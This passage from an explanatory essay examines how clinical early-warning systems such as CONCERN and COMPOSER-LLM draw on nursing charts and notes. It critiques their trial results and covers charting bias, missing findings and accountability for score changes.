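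The adjusted ratios imply about 100 fewer deaths with CONCERN than with usual care (181/0.644 − 181), and about 100 more transfers (505 − 505/1.249). If a third of the extra transferred patients later died, the number of deaths prevented would be nearer 67. If all of them died, which is very unlikely, the whole benefit could disappear. A count of all deaths in hospital, including those after a transfer, would resolve this uncertainty.

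The unadjusted death rates also exaggerate the benefit. NEJM Journal Watch gives them as 0.55% with CONCERN and 0.95% with usual care, or one death prevented for every 250 patients. But 12 of the usual-care units were intensive care units, compared with 9 of the CONCERN units, and intensive care patients are more likely to die. The adjusted figure, which accounts for this difference, implies about one death prevented for every 295 patients.

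Patients also moved between units. The researchers attributed each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift, so if a patient deteriorated under usual care and then died in a unit with CONCERN, the death could be counted in the CONCERN group. The pandemic also disrupted the trial and delayed it by a year in one of the two health systems. Still, the trial is the strongest evidence so far that a model can help patients by drawing on nurses' judgement, without a separate reviewer.

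More transfers require more beds, and Peter Liu, who reviewed the trial for JournalFeed, suggests that hospitals increase their intensive care capacity before adopting the system. The extra transfers may be how CONCERN saves lives. An analysis of 54 trial patients in Rossetti (2026), *Nurse-Driven, Human-Centered AI*, links each additional hour between a rise in the score and the transfer to 28% higher odds of death. That figure could be badly off because the analysis covers so few patients and doctors chose when to transfer them.

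### If nurses chart differently

Rossetti says that CONCERN would not work without nurses' decisions (Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*). Suppose a patient is due to be checked every four hours, but he looks grey, so his nurse would normally come back every hour. If the green icon reassures her and she waits the full four hours, CONCERN has no extra checks to detect, and the icon stays green. A nurse who defers too much to an ordinary risk score fails to correct an error, but with CONCERN she also removes the information that would have changed the score.

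The reverse could happen if a hospital required hourly checks for every patient with a yellow icon. The model might treat those checks as a sign of worry and turn the icon red. The trial hospitals kept their existing procedures, so the trial didn't test a rule like this.

Charting also varies for reasons that have nothing to do with the patient. In CODEX Learning Hub's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher, notes that charting differs between hospitals, units and individual nurses, and that nurses on a busy shift may enter vital signs late. She adds that the system may encourage nurses to show their worry through charting. That would help if they did it honestly, but a nurse who wanted a doctor's attention could add entries until the icon changed.

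Rossetti expects AI to change how nurses work and document, and therefore the data that models receive. For example, a patch that automatically measured every patient's pulse once a minute would make the number of pulse readings useless as a sign that a nurse is worried. Nobody seems to have measured how much such changes would worsen CONCERN's predictions. It is somewhat reassuring that a model trained on records from 2015 to 2019 still appeared to work in 2020 to 2022, when the pandemic had disrupted nurses' routines.

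Nurses may also write fewer notes about some patients. Rossetti reports an average of 2.34 nursing notes for patients whose main language was English and 1.87 for other patients, though this could be due to chance. If the difference is real, a model that treats notes as a sign of nurses' worry might underestimate the risk for patients whose main language isn't English.

Such errors would be hard to spot, because a green icon gives nobody a reason to look. In a chart review that Rossetti describes, clinicians agreed with CONCERN in 36 of 37 cases. But they checked only 5 of the 128 patients whose icon had always been green, and the one disagreement was among those 5. In *The CONCERN Implementation Toolkit*, Cato, Dykes and colleagues mention plans for three more sites, where differences in charting will be a useful test.

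### COMPOSER-LLM

A language model can use what staff write, not only when and how often they write it. At the University of California San Diego, Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, added one to COMPOSER, a model that predicts sepsis up to four hours ahead from vital signs, test results and other coded data. The original COMPOSER could already mark unfamiliar cases as "indeterminate", as Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*. The new version, COMPOSER-LLM, consults the notes when the score is uncertain:

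1. COMPOSER computes a score from 0 to 1 every hour. Above 0.75, the system issues an alert. Below 0.5, it does nothing.
2. For scores in between, software searches the patient's notes for passages relevant to each of about 50 signs and symptoms, such as fever or confusion.
3. The language model answers "Yes" or "No" for each sign, with a short justification. It does this three times, and the majority answer counts.
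4. A formula uses the answers to rank 19 conditions by likelihood: severe sepsis and 18 others, many of which can look like it.
5. The system issues an alert if severe sepsis is among the top five and the language model has found a suspicion of bacterial infection.

The researchers ran the system on live data in two emergency departments for six weeks in 2024, covering 754 visits. Adding the notes raised positive predictive value from 25.1% to 58.2% and left sensitivity unchanged at 70.8%. In a 20-bed unit, false alarms would fall from about 16 a day to 4.

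The true reduction is probably smaller, because the researchers counted true and false alarms differently. An alert for a patient with sepsis counted as correct if sepsis was anywhere in the top five, but an alert for a patient without it counted as false only if sepsis was at the top of the list. Suppose 100 patients without sepsis trigger alerts from the middle band, and sepsis is at the top for 30 of them. Staff would get 100 false alarms, but the researchers would count only 30.

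The sensitivity is also overstated, because the study included only patients who scored above 0.5 at least once and so left out anyone with sepsis whose score stayed lower. The language model never receives the notes of patients whose scores fall outside the band, a limitation of any rule that selects cases by uncertainty.

The test couldn't show whether the alerts would have helped patients, because staff never saw them during the six weeks. Two researchers checked 50 of the false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. Those alerts might have been useful, although a doctor who had already written down the suspicion may not have needed one.

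The language model did badly when the researchers simply asked it whether a patient in the middle band had sepsis. That version of the system had a sensitivity of 34.4% and a PPV of 35.1% on older records. The model was more useful when it found facts in the notes and a separate formula weighed them. Meehl's clinicians likewise noticed useful things but combined them badly.

### When the notes don't mention something

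COMPOSER-LLM's language model has to output "Yes" or "No" for a symptom even if the notes never mention it. If it outputs "No", a symptom nobody asked about counts the same as one the doctor checked for and ruled out. *Assessing the performance of paediatric early warning scores* similarly assumed that some missing measurements were normal.

Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, tested how this assumption affects six common clinical scores. One is HEART, which sorts patients with chest pain into low risk (0 to 3 points), moderate (4 to 6) and high (7 or more). Suppose a patient's notes support 2 points but don't mention troponin, a blood test for heart damage that can add up to 2 more. The true score is between 2 and 4. Software that treats the missing result as normal gives 2 points and puts the patient in the low-risk group, although he may belong in the moderate one.

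Alternatively, the language model can label each finding as present, absent or unknown. Ordinary code then calculates the lowest and highest possible scores and sends a clinician only the unknowns that could change the category. In the example, the clinician would need to check troponin. If the notes supported 0 points, the score could reach only 2, so the clinician would have nothing to check.

| 1,200 invented cases | Missing treated as normal | Ask only what matters | Ask about everything missing |
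|---|---|---|---|
| Correct category | 91.2% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Category too low | 8.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Questions per case | 0.21 | 0.92 | 1.78 |

These cases had tidy notes written by a language model, and a simulated clinician who always answered correctly when the answer was available. Vera Zúñiga also deliberately left the category open in half of the notes, so 8.5% isn't an estimate of how often real hospitals would make this mistake. When the simulated clinician sometimes gave wrong answers or none, the "ask only what matters" method got 87.0% of categories right. But in 584 published reports of real patients, the written facts settled the category in only 52%, and for HEART in only 13%, so gaps in notes are common even in reports that doctors prepared for publication.

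With this method, Mr Doyle's practice would ask about missed insulin only for patients who score between 12.5% and 30%, since the answer can't change anyone else's group, but someone would still have to ask Mr Doyle.

Assuming that a blank means neglect can be just as dangerous. In Rossetti's hypothetical example, a nurse withholds a patient's insulin because his meal hasn't arrived, and gives him crackers. The software treats the unrecorded dose as an oversight and recommends the insulin, a junior doctor gives it, and the patient's blood sugar falls critically low.

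### Facts nobody wrote down

Software that reads notes can't find information that isn't in them. *Patients', Relatives' and Healthcare Professionals' Experiences and Perceptions of Raising Concerns* examined the care of 12 hospital patients who had become seriously ill. The researchers interviewed 11 relatives, but only one patient's case notes recorded a relative's concern. A nurse at the bedside could have asked the other relatives. Mr Doyle's notes contain nothing about his missed injections, so even a very capable language model would leave his score at 28%.

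Suppose a visiting nurse writes "several unopened boxes of insulin in fridge", and software raises the patient's score to 54%. The log can include the exact sentence and its date. Vera Zúñiga's software rejects any finding whose supporting quotation doesn't appear word for word in the notes. This is a better record than an entry that says only "clinical judgement". But the insulin might have belonged to the patient's late wife, and nobody has decided whether the sentence supports the change. The nurse was recording what she saw and may not know that her note affected a score. If the practice wants a named person to answer for the change, someone has to check it, at least when it moves a patient across the threshold.

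With CONCERN, it is even harder to say who is responsible. An icon may turn red because of dozens of entries by several nurses, none of whom decided to raise the patient's risk level.

### Where the saved time could go

A hospital might accept these losses because reviewing scores takes staff away from patients. *Nurses' Experiences After Implementation of an Organization-Wide Electronic Medical Record* reports nurses' complaints that they spent more time on the record than with their patients, and a review step adds to their screen time. Rossetti argues that hospitals should protect the time nurses spend watching over patients. A system like CONCERN also gets its most useful data from that time.

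In Mr Doyle's practice, reviewing 1,000 charts takes 50 hours. If software did that work well enough, the nurse could use the time to make 300 ten-minute calls, enough to ring each of the 150 patients who score between 12.5% and 30%, including Mr Doyle, twice a year. But the practice gets those calls only if it keeps paying for the nurse's 50 hours. Cutting those hours would save money, but the practice would lose the person most likely to find out about the insulin.
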